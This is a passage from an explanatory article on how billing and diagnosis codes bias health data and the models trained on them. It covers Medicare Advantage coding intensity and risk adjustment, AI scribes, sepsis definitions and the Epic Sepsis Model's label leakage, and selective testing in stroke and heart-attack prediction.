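A second, larger effect comes from which people join private plans. People with the same risk score can differ widely in what they spend. One woman with diabetes and high blood pressure might see a specialist every month, while another with the same codes goes once a year. Those who join private plans tend to resemble the second woman, so their scores overpredict their costs even if every code is correct. MedPAC calls this favourable selection. To measure it, MedPAC compares what people spent before they joined, when private insurers had no influence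 over their codes, with what their scores predicted, and then estimates how that gap changes over time. In 2023, private-plan members would have cost traditional Medicare 91% of what their scores predicted.

MedPAC projects that favourable selection will add $57 billion to Medicare's payments in 2026. Without selection and coding, private plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. Combined with the added payments from coding, these amounts give a net excess of $76 billion, or 14% more than Medicare would spend on the same people in its traditional programme. This 14% refers to total payments in 2026 and is unrelated to the 14% difference in scores in 2024.

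In 2024, coding intensity at the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. The statutory cut is the same for all insurers, so those that code lightly lose money and the heaviest coders keep most of their gain.

That gain also helps them attract members. MedPAC illustrates this with two plans that each spend $900 a month per member in a county where the official benchmark is $952. The first has an average score of 0.97, which lowers its benchmark to $923. It may spend 65% of the $23 between its benchmark and its spending, or $15, mainly on extras such as dental care. The second plan has the same members but records more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03 and leaves it $52 to spend. A plan with a score of 0.97 and the top quality rating gets $49, still less than the second plan.

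### Where the extra codes come from

Insurers can often guess which diagnoses are missing. A member with an insulin prescription probably has diabetes, and a member who had a heart failure code last year probably still has heart failure. Some insurers send doctors a form listing such suspected conditions and pay them for completing it or for each code they submit. Insurers that own medical practices can also compare the diagnoses those practices record. MedPAC cites a report of one company that uses a dashboard to do this for chronic conditions across its physician groups.

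In a chart review, a nurse or medical assistant reads the doctor's notes from a past visit, looks for diagnoses that the claim left out, and adds them to the data for CMS. Some insurers use AI to pick the charts most likely to bring in money. MedPAC counted 33.2 million HCCs on chart reviews in the records for 2022. About 9 million of them (27%) appeared nowhere else in that year's hospital and doctor records, and these were worth about $24 billion in payments in 2023.

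Some of those diagnoses are real, since a doctor may treat a condition and leave it off the bill. But several lawsuits allege that insurers used chart reviews to find new codes without checking the ones they had already submitted. Such a review can only add codes, so it captures more of the patients' real illnesses but leaves every false diagnosis in place.

Health risk assessments review a person's health, sometimes using self-reported information. They are part of a yearly wellness visit, which is available in both parts of Medicare, and insurers also arrange them in members' homes. MedPAC found 5.7 million HCCs in 2022 that were based only on an assessment, with no sign of treatment for the condition that year. These HCCs accounted for about $15 billion in payments in 2023. About 80% of that money came from assessments at wellness visits or similar preventive examinations, although home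 visits have attracted much of the criticism.

MedPAC estimates that chart reviews and health risk assessments together explain about half of the difference in coding. Since 2016 it has recommended that diagnoses found only on an assessment not affect payment, and it says that dropping chart reviews would be consistent with its approach. Excluding these diagnoses makes sense for payment, because the money is for treating people and nobody treated these conditions. A researcher who wants to know who has kidney disease would still count an early case that a nurse finds at a home visit, because the patient has the disease even if no doctor acts on it for two years.

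### The V28 model and the rule for 2027

CMS has mostly tried to reduce the difference by changing which codes earn money. Between 2024 and 2026 it phased in V28, a new version of its model that drops or limits the conditions that private plans recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. Angina, a type of chest pain, no longer counts. Diabetes still counts, but its three categories now have the same weight. Private plans had recorded diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare, and diabetes without complications less often.

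MedPAC estimates that coding intensity in 2024 was about 9% when measured with V28 and about 18% with the previous version. Coding intensity generally fell most for the insurers that coded most, but the reductions were uneven. Three insurers that had been between 14.5% and 14.9% under the old version were at 8.6%, 0.5% and 11.8% under V28.

However, V28 left existing diagnoses in medical records, so a developer who trains a model on those records will still find doubtful codes for conditions such as angina. The fall in risk scores shows that Medicare now pays less for such codes, not that the codes have become more accurate. But insurers now have less reason to look for new cases of the conditions that V28 dropped.

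In January 2026 CMS proposed refitting the model to diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024. It also proposed to stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which the insurer had not connected to the record of any particular visit or service. Mondaq's *CMS Proposes CY 2027 Growth Rate And Changes To Risk Adjustment* (2026) reports that the agency was concerned that some insurers were submitting such reviews in place of proper visit records. AHIP (2026), the insurers' trade association, supported newer data and limits on unlinked reviews, but objected that the proposals, together with low projected payment growth, would leave payments to plans well below the cost of care.

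In its final decision on April 6, 2026, CMS said it would exclude diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews starting in 2027, except for people who move from one private insurer to another. The exception presumably exists because the new insurer has no visit records from before the move. CMS did not adopt the refitted model. It kept V28, partly to give insurers more time to adjust to it, according to TechTarget's *Insurers get a 2.48% MA pay bump after close call* (2026). CMS also raised payments by 2.48%, after proposing 0.09%, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Rate Notice for Medicare Parts C and D (CY 2027)*.

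The rule is narrower than MedPAC's approach because it still counts diagnoses from health risk assessments and from chart reviews that an insurer links to a visit. V28 is based on diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019, so the weights for 2027 will reflect how doctors in traditional Medicare coded almost a decade earlier. In its January fact sheet, CMS (2026) expected the underlying coding trend to raise private plans' scores by another 2.45% on average in 2027.

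### Fuller records or false ones

A private plan can raise its scores by recording more real illnesses (a higher s in the earlier formula) or more false diagnoses (a higher f). Both bring in the same money, but the false diagnoses make the record less accurate.

MedPAC accepts that private plans document some illnesses more completely and that doctors in traditional Medicare leave diagnoses off their claims. It also says that available data often cannot separate the causes of the difference, but it considers the payments too high whatever the cause. The payment weights came from traditional Medicare, so a plan that records more diagnoses than traditional Medicare doctors would have recorded gets more than the programme would otherwise have spent, even if every code is accurate.

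Insurers have argued that their members really are sicker. MedPAC's method assumes that people with the same demographic characteristics are equally ill, so if the insurers are right, it counts some real illness as coding. MedPAC answers that adding further characteristics made little difference to its estimates, and that several recent studies using other methods produced slightly higher figures. One of these studies followed people who switched from traditional Medicare to private plans and found a difference of 18.6% in 2021. Geruso and Layton's approach also largely avoids the insurers' objection, because it doesn't require the two groups to be equally healthy. CMS has been more cautious than MedPAC in acting on such estimates. It has legal authority to cut scores by more than 5.9% but has never done so.

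Clinical measurements partly show whether patients in private plans are sicker than those in traditional Medicare. MedPAC describes a study by Oseran and colleagues that used medical records and laboratory data and adjusted for age and sex. It found that diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. A different study, of the diagnoses that determine payment, found obesity recorded 96% more often in private plans and one stage of kidney disease 56% more often. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the payment codes differ more than the patients do, but weaker evidence that codes are false, because doctors in traditional Medicare may see that a patient is obese and have no reason to write it on a claim.

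Another study in MedPAC's review tracked patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care practices, many of which take a share of the insurer's payment. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. They did not use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. If the doctors had been finding serious illness that others had missed, at least some of the patients would probably have started taking drugs for it.

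The most direct evidence of false records comes from auditors who compare codes with medical notes. The inspector general of the US health department audited diagnoses it considered high-risk in at least 30 private-plan contracts and found that the notes did not support 70% of them. The error rate was 96% for acute stroke codes that appeared on only one doctor's claim and on no hospital record. Most of those patients had probably had a stroke in the past, but a past stroke has a separate code that brings no extra payment. The auditors picked codes that looked suspicious, so the 70% rate does not apply to all codes.

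An audit for unsupported codes also measures something different from MedPAC's estimate of coding intensity. If doctors in traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage enter the same false stroke code equally often, an auditor will find errors but MedPAC will find no difference in coding. If Medicare Advantage plans record real obesity that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out, MedPAC will find a difference even though an auditor will find nothing wrong.

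The distinction has ended up in court. In 2012, CMS planned to allow for errors in traditional Medicare's own claims when calculating how much an insurer must repay after an audit. The reasoning was that false codes in those claims lower the average cost for each code, and therefore its weight. An insurer that had to delete all its false codes but still received the lower weight for its true ones would then be underpaid. CMS dropped the allowance in a 2023 rule, and Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued. In September 2025, a federal court struck down the rule because of how CMS had made and justified the change, but did not resolve the statistical argument. CMS has appealed.

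### What AI note-taking tools do to the record

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note. Some products also suggest billing codes. A scribe that doesn't suggest codes may still affect them, because a longer note can support more codes and mentions conditions that a tired doctor might have left out.

A study in *JAMA Network Open* by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compared doctors there who adopted a scribe with doctors who did not. UCSF reports that the study covered 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted the tool, and nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. Adopters had 2.8% more visits and generated 5.8% more relative value units, the units Medicare uses to price doctors' services. The additional units were worth about $3,044 a year per physician.

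Those two figures suggest that about half of the increase came from seeing more patients and the rest from billing about 3% more per visit. The extra 3% could reflect more work during each visit or higher codes for the same work, and the lead author, A Jay Holmgren, said this question remained open. Insurers did not deny adopters' claims more often, which offers some reassurance about the paperwork, but a thorough note can meet an insurer's standards whether or not the patient needed a more complex visit. The study also covers a single health system, where doctors chose whether to use a scribe.

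*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, an analysis by the health data company Trilliant Health, covers six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points, reaching 80% at one system. For established patients, the share rose by 7 to 12 points.

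These increases cannot be attributed to AI, because the analysis had no comparison group of health systems without scribes and most of the period came before such tools were common. New rules in 2021 could also have raised billing levels on their own. They let doctors choose the level by the difficulty of their decisions or the length of the visit, with less emphasis on the history and physical examination. Trilliant Health's earlier work had found a similar shift across physician offices. The codes describe how demanding a visit was. They are not diagnoses and do not enter a risk score, although a fuller note may affect both.

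Trilliant Health considers better documentation a more likely explanation than fraud, partly because fraud would require some conspiracy between vendors or doctors at unrelated health systems. That reason is somewhat persuasive. Its argument that the software follows set rules is less so, because rules often leave a choice between two defensible codes, and the analysis itself describes software that arranges codes to bring the highest payment.

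In the fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), the American Hospital Association says claims that AI tools have driven up coding are unsubstantiated. It attributes the trend to older and sicker patients, changes in coding guidelines and the movement of simpler cases out of hospital. As evidence, it cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the average case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are. But hospitals calculate that index largely from the diagnoses and procedures they record, so it would also rise if they coded more thoroughly, even if their patients were no sicker.

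The association argues more convincingly that some insurers automatically pay hospitals and doctors for a less complex service than the one billed, without reading the notes, while telling Medicare that their members are unusually ill. It cites MedPAC's estimate that coding added $40 billion to Medicare's payments to private plans in 2025, though MedPAC has since lowered that figure to $28 billion.

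### Using a model under the other payment rule

CMS's risk model shows how errors can arise when a model is trained on diagnosis codes from one payment system and used in the other. Suppose each system covers 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a certain disease and cost $10,000 a year each. The other 800 cost $5,000 each, so the true average is $6,000. Traditional Medicare records the diagnosis for 60% of the sick people and for nobody else. The 120 people with a code cost $10,000 on average, and the 880 without one cost $5,455, because 80 of them are sick. The regression sets a base cost of $5,455 and adds $4,545 for the code.

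On traditional records this model predicts the average cost exactly. In a private plan it does not.

| Records the model receives | People with the code | Predicted cost per person | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: 60% of the sick, no false records | 120 | $6,000 | 0% |
| Private: 90% of the sick, no false records | 180 | $6,273 | +4.5% |
| Private: 90% of the sick, 5% of the healthy | 220 | $6,455 | +7.6% |

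In the second row, the plan records only real illness, but the prediction is still too high. The base cost already includes the average expense of people whose illnesses traditional Medicare failed to record, so the model counts part of that expense twice when the plan records those illnesses. A uniform cut of 4.3% would correct the second row, but it would underpay a plan that coded like traditional Medicare. MedPAC's proposal to use two years of diagnoses addresses the cause more directly, because a doctor who leaves a chronic disease off this year's claims may well have listed it last year.

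A model trained to predict the diagnosis itself from the private records in the last row learns a rate of 22%. In traditional Medicare, where 12% of people have the code, it will seem to predict nearly twice as many cases as there are, even though 22% is much closer to the true rate of 20% than 12% is. If a developer recalibrates the model to match the traditional Medicare records, its predictions will move further from the true rate.

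Diagnosis codes also cause errors when models use them as inputs. In traditional Medicare, a code for vascular disease usually means that a doctor was treating the condition. In a private plan, it may come from a chart review or a questionnaire and describe a milder case. A model trained on traditional Medicare records to predict hospital admissions will therefore tend to overestimate the risk for private-plan members with that code. A model trained on private-plan records may underestimate the risk for someone whose doctor recorded the code because she was seriously ill.

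Adding each person's system as an input to the model would help only a little because private insurers differ so much from one another. The incentives also change over time. Angina codes in training data from 2022 earned insurers money, but by 2026 the same codes earned them nothing. A language model trained to assign codes from clinical notes would also learn these habits, along with those of the coders and insurers that produced its examples.

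## Sepsis in billing records and in clinical data

Sepsis is the body's extreme response to an infection, which stops its own organs from working properly. About a third of the people who die in American hospitals have it. No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, whereas a doctor who doubts a diabetes code can look up the patient's blood sugar. The early signs are vague. A blood culture shows whether microbes grow in the patient's blood, but Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) report in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* that only 17.2% of sepsis patients had a positive culture at any time during their stay. A doctor therefore has to judge whether the patient has an infection and, if so, whether it is making her kidneys or lungs fail.

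### Definitions written for different purposes

Several written definitions are meant to standardise that judgement. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which an international task force published in 2016. It requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades how badly the organs are failing. Software that applies the definition to hospital records usually treats an infection as suspected if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics at about the same time.

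SEP-1, Medicare's quality measure for hospitals, uses older criteria. It requires two signs of general inflammation, such as fever or a fast heartbeat, and one failing organ within six hours of each other. According to *Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria*, Medicare finds the cases for this measure through discharge codes, so a hospital's score leaves out patients whose sepsis it did not code. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a third definition for national statistics, which requires a blood culture, a failing organ and, for most patients, at least four days of antibiotics. Studies of insurance claims count bills with a sepsis code or, in looser versions, bills with one code for an infection and another for organ failure.

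These definitions identify different patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to the same 198,494 visits to a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States and found 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the CDC definition and 2,366 under SEP-1. The median time of onset was 1.7 hours after arrival under the CDC definition and 5.8 hours under SEP-1, a large difference for a model meant to give early warning.

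### Two trends from the same hospitals

Insurance claims had long suggested that sepsis in the United States was becoming more common and less deadly. Rhee and colleagues checked this against the records of 7.8 million adult hospital stays between 2009 and 2014, counting the cases in two ways. Their claims count used the billing codes for severe sepsis and septic shock. Their clinical count instead used criteria much like the CDC's, with organ failure shown by evidence such as a doubling of creatinine or the start of mechanical ventilation.

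| Average change per year, 2009–2014 | Claims | Clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hospital patients with sepsis | +10.3% | +0.6% (may be chance) |
| Share of sepsis patients who died in hospital | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Share who died in hospital or left for a hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% (may be chance) |

Over five years, the claims figures compound to a 63% rise in sepsis and a 30% fall in its death rate. In the clinical data, sepsis hardly became more common and the death rate fell by about 15%. Part of that smaller fall occurred because hospitals sent a growing share of sepsis patients to hospices, so more of them died outside the hospital.

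Doctors had become more alert to sepsis, and hospitals could earn more by coding it. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, an earlier study, cites evidence that both changes led doctors to diagnose and code it more diligently. In the 2017 data, the share of patients meeting the clinical criteria who also had a sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. An increase of about a fifth is too small to produce a 63% rise, so hospitals probably also gave the code to more patients who did not meet the criteria. Rhee and colleagues think better recognition of less severe cases explains much of the gap. Including more mild cases would make sepsis look both more common and less deadly, because those patients are less likely to die.

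To check the two counts, doctors read the full notes of 510 stays without knowing how the hospital had coded them. The codes had caught 32.3% of the true cases and the clinical criteria 69.7%, though with so few records the real figures could be well above or below these. Roughly a quarter of the cases flagged by codes and 30% of those flagged by the clinical criteria were not sepsis. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, a review of patient records from 2019, found an even larger shortfall in the codes. It identified sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients, while sepsis codes alone gave a rate of 1.0%.

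The clinical count is better than the claims count, but it also depends on what doctors do. A patient can be counted only if somebody orders a blood culture, and the researchers assumed that any laboratory value nobody had measured was normal. Some of the false positives were patients whose doctors had suspected an infection that they turned out not to have. Doctors were also ordering more tests every year for lactate, which builds up in the blood of very ill people, so Rhee and colleagues left the test out of their main trend. When they put it back, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year.

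Sepsis codes can also miss a rise. In *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, clinical data show sepsis increasing by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018, while the codes show it falling by 4.0% a year. A model trained on codes from either place would learn a trend that the clinical data do not support.

### Moving the sickest patients to another code

Many patients with severe pneumonia also have sepsis or respiratory failure, and the hospital has to choose one condition as the principal diagnosis. That choice can change the recorded death rate for each condition even if patient outcomes stay the same.

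Suppose a hospital codes 1,000 patients as having pneumonia, of whom 56 die, and 100 as having sepsis, of whom 30 die. The pneumonia group includes 100 severe cases, of whom 20 die. The next year the hospital admits identical patients but codes those 100 severe cases as sepsis.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Coded as pneumonia | 56 deaths in 1,000 (5.6%) | 36 deaths in 900 (4.0%) |
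| Coded as sepsis | 30 deaths in 100 (30%) | 50 deaths in 200 (25%) |
| Both together | 86 deaths in 1,100 (7.8%) | 86 deaths in 1,100 (7.8%) |

The death rate falls in both categories because the severe cases were more likely to die than the average pneumonia patient but less likely than the average sepsis patient.

In a 2012 *JAMA* paper, Lindenauer and colleagues reported a similar pattern in a national sample of US hospital stays. Between 2003 and 2009, stays with pneumonia as the principal diagnosis fell by 27.4%, and their death rate fell from 5.8% to 4.2%. Stays with sepsis as the principal diagnosis and pneumonia as a secondary one rose by 177.6%, and their death rate fell from 25.1% to 22.2%. The death rate for stays with respiratory failure as the principal diagnosis and pneumonia as a secondary one fell from 25.1% to 19.2%. But for all three groups combined, the death rate, adjusted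 for age and sex, rose slightly from 8.3% to 8.8%.

After further adjustment for patients' other illnesses, the combined rate fell to 7.8%, though that adjustment also relies on codes, which may have become more complete over time. According to Infection Control Today, the study's possible explanations for the shift were broader guidelines, a national sepsis campaign and higher payments for sepsis and respiratory failure.

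Recoding probably explains only part of the longer-term fall in recorded pneumonia mortality. *Mortality Reduction among Pneumonia Patients Still Substantial* reports that the adjusted odds of death fell by 50% between 1993 and 2005 for patients with pneumonia as the principal diagnosis, and by 30% when the analysis included patients coded under sepsis and respiratory failure.

The choice of code also affects comparisons between hospitals. Most US hospitals publish a death rate for pneumonia that leaves out patients whose principal diagnosis is sepsis or respiratory failure. In *Variation in Diagnostic Coding of Patients With Pneumonia*, Rothberg, Pekow and colleagues (2014) recalculated in-hospital death rates with those patients included. Among the fifth of hospitals that used those two diagnoses most, 40.9% got a worse rating and 7.6% a better one. Among the fifth that used them least,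 20.0% got a better rating and none got a worse one. A model that learns the risk of death from patients coded with pneumonia would make the same mistake as the published ratings. It would rate severe pneumonia as less dangerous wherever hospitals coded the worst cases as sepsis or respiratory failure.

### A label timed by the doctor's response

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals use. It developed the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model on 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018. The model, a form of logistic regression, recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient several times an hour and alerts staff when the score is high.

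According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the tool's training label counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Both parts of the label therefore depend on a clinician having noticed the disease.

If a patient develops sepsis at noon but her doctor first suspects it at four o'clock, and then orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the label puts the onset at four. In training, the model learns what tends to appear in the file shortly before such an order. An extra blood test or an earlier antibiotic may be a better clue than a rising pulse because it reflects a doctor's worry, like the night-time blood counts in the Boston records. A patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed and unbilled counts as healthy, just as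 untested patients often do.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The researchers based their definition of sepsis on criteria from the CDC and Medicare. They measured the model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model sent alerts for 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

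Epic objected to the alert threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's view that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would also miss more cases, and changing it would not affect the AUROC. How sepsis was labeled explains the disagreement better. Dutta and colleagues mention another evaluation, by Cull and colleagues, that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83. The populations differed, but a model trained on billed sepsis should do better when the test also uses codes.

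### Removing predictions made after doctors had acted

A warning has limited value if the doctor has already begun treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, then recalculated the model's performance using fewer and fewer of its scores.

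| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model's alerts were correct about as often as if it had picked patients at random.

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had acted before the patient met the criteria. One likely reason is that SEP-1 rewards hospitals for treating early. An alarm that went off whenever a doctor placed one of these orders would therefore have flagged about 85% of cases before their official onset, more than twice the model's 38%. But it would have caused many false alarms and given doctors no new information. Kamran and colleagues use the term label leakage for this problem, in which information about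 the answer gets into the model's inputs. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) reports that the researchers suspect some of the health data the model uses encodes doctors' suspicions.

Leakage may not explain the whole drop. A patient's file contains fewer orders early in a stay, so the model had less information. The researchers also gave each stay its highest score up to the cut-off, and a stay cut off after three hours has fewer chances to reach a high score than one that runs to discharge. Still, the drop was largest when they removed scores from after a blood culture order (to 0.53) and smallest when they did the same for fluids (to 0.61). A culture order is a fairly specific sign that a doctor suspects infection, whereas patients get fluids for many reasons.

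### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that uses an ensemble of decision trees. Its label is Sepsis-3 instead of billed sepsis, and each health system can train it on its own patients. By August 2025, Epic said, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Across the systems, the new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. Using only predictions made before the doctor's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. The new version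 is clearly better, but Epic changed the label, the type of model and the training data together, so the comparison cannot show how much the new label contributed.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold that achieved this ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another. Depending on the site, the evaluation left out 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available.

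Dutta and colleagues tested the new version without showing its scores to doctors. It had an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for SEP-1 and 0.85 for the CDC definition. However, in 68% of the visits, the emergency department treated the patient and sent them home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, where it is harder to tell patients with sepsis from those without it.

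They report no significant loss of accuracy when they kept only scores from before treatment. But when they removed scores from after the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although the alerts became more precise by one measure.

The Sepsis-3 label still depends on doctors' decisions. These studies count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody suspects is labeled negative. A high AUROC before the first order shows that the model can anticipate a doctor's suspicion, which is useful if it leads to earlier treatment, but it doesn't show that the model finds patients whom doctors would have missed. A live alert can also make its own prediction count as correct by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the definition requires. The alerts in the four-system study were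 live, but Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, so this effect was probably small.

Dutta and colleagues know of only one study in which the Epic model may have improved patients' outcomes. Cull and colleagues compared a hospital before and after it introduced alerts based on the original version, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterward. They identified patients by billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases to the count. That would have lowered the recorded death rate even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

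## Missed heart attacks and unexplained knee pain

A stroke damages the brain whether or not anyone recognises it. It reaches a hospital's records only if the patient seeks care, a doctor suspects a stroke and orders a scan, and somebody enters the diagnosis. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, looked at what a model learns from such records. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted recorded strokes from patients' diagnoses in the previous year. Its top predictors were:

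- an earlier stroke
- cardiovascular disease
- accidental injury
- a benign breast lump
- a colonoscopy
- sinusitis

An earlier stroke and cardiovascular disease make biological sense as predictors, because people with damaged arteries are more likely to have a stroke. The other four have no obvious effect on the brain's blood supply, but they are common among people who use a lot of health care. Most people with blocked sinuses wait for them to clear, so a diagnosis of sinusitis often means someone saw a doctor about a minor complaint. Screening finds many breast lumps, and many colonoscopies are screening tests. People with no regular doctor tend to miss both kinds of screening. People who readily see a doctor are also more likely to get a scan after waking with a numb hand, so doctors are more likely to record their small strokes than those of people who avoid care.

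People who have had sinusitis are therefore more likely to have their strokes recorded, so a model will give them higher stroke risk scores even if they have strokes no more often than other people. A hospital that used these scores to decide who gets a scan would scan the same people even more often and record more of their strokes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that models trained on badly measured health data can magnify errors in human judgement as well as reproduce them. Inflammation might conceivably link sinusitis to stroke, but it would not explain why having had a colonoscopy also predicts a stroke diagnosis.

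Some patients are also recorded as having strokes they did not have. *A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage Using Administrative Data* reports that about 30% of patients admitted to hospital with typical stroke symptoms turn out to have something else, such as a seizure or a migraine. Strokes can also look like other illnesses. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that doctors in Florida were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. They could count the missed cases because later evidence can reveal a stroke that the first doctor missed.

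### Testing for a blocked artery

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) uses later evidence in a similar way to study heart attacks, defined as new blockages in the arteries that supply the heart. The symptoms can be as mild as nausea or a slight squeezing in the chest, and acid reflux can cause both. Emergency doctors have two cheap tests for judging the risk. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test looks for troponin, a protein that dying heart muscle releases. Neither test can confirm a blockage. That requires catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. If there is a blockage, the cardiologist can open it at once with a stent, a small metal tube. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and can damage the kidneys or cause a stroke, so doctors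 sometimes order a cheaper "stress test" first, using exercise or a drug.

The study covered 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. It left out people aged 80 or over and those with serious conditions such as advanced cancer. Doctors ordered catheterisation or a stress test after 2.9% of visits. The labels were selective because nobody knew what a test would have shown after the other 97% of visits.

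The researchers trained a model on tested patients, using 16,405 variables available when each patient arrived. They counted a test as positive if the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, which happened in 14.6% of cases. They checked the model's predictions on patients kept out of the training data. About 1% of tests were positive in the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% in the highest tenth.

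This spread shows that doctors tested many people who were unlikely to benefit. Testing cost $89,714 per year of life saved overall, which looks like good value by American standards, but it cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved for the fifth of tested patients at lowest risk and $46,017 for the fifth at highest risk. By this calculation, 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for judging whether care is worth its price.

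The label depends on a cardiologist's decision to treat, so it is wrong whenever a patient gets an unnecessary stent. Such errors would make tests look more useful than they are, so they do not weaken the finding of over-testing.

### Finding heart attacks that nobody tested for

Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group. This could mean that they missed many heart attacks, or that they had information the model lacked. They could see how ill a patient looked, hear her describe the pain and read her ECG.

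The model's predictions suggest that doctors' extra information mattered a great deal. The patients set aside to check the model had 266 positive tests. If the predictions were also right for untested patients, testing the high-risk ones would have produced another 2,738 positive tests, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider implausible. When they added ECG recordings for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. A model trained only on tested patients therefore overestimated the risk for untested ones. Labelling every untested patient as healthy would have led it to underestimate their risk.

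The researchers instead looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted later diagnoses or treatment of a heart attack confirmed by a troponin test, dangerous heart rhythms, resuscitation and death. For untreated patients, they write the chance of such an event as:

P(event) = μ + ζ·b

Here b is the probability that the patient has a blockage, μ is the risk of an event without one, and ζ is the risk that an untreated blockage adds. Nobody knows μ or ζ exactly. But if doctors had correctly judged that their untested patients were safe, b would be close to zero and events would be rare, whatever the model predicted.

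Overall, events followed 1.1% of visits by untested patients, below the 2% at which doctors should consider testing under widely used clinical rules. The rate was 8.26% in the two highest-risk groups, which made up about 0.9% of untested patients, and 15.6% in the highest group alone.

Doctors are unlikely to have recognised the danger and left these patients untested because they were too frail for treatment. Doctors give an ECG and a troponin test to almost anyone they suspect of heart trouble, including people too ill for surgery. Yet among untested patients in the top quarter of risk, the event rate was 4.3% for those who had not had an ECG and 6.6% for those who had not had a troponin test. Doctors had apparently not suspected a heart problem in these people.

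The record of these later events still depends partly on institutions. Apart from deaths, the study counted an event only if the patient returned to the same health system. It would miss a patient who distrusted the hospital that had sent her home and went to a different system when she had a heart attack. The study identified dangerous heart rhythms from diagnosis and procedure codes, and it counted a heart attack only if there was a troponin result, which exists only if a doctor ordered the test on the return visit. It took deaths from US Social Security data, which do not give a cause, so some may have been unrelated to the heart.

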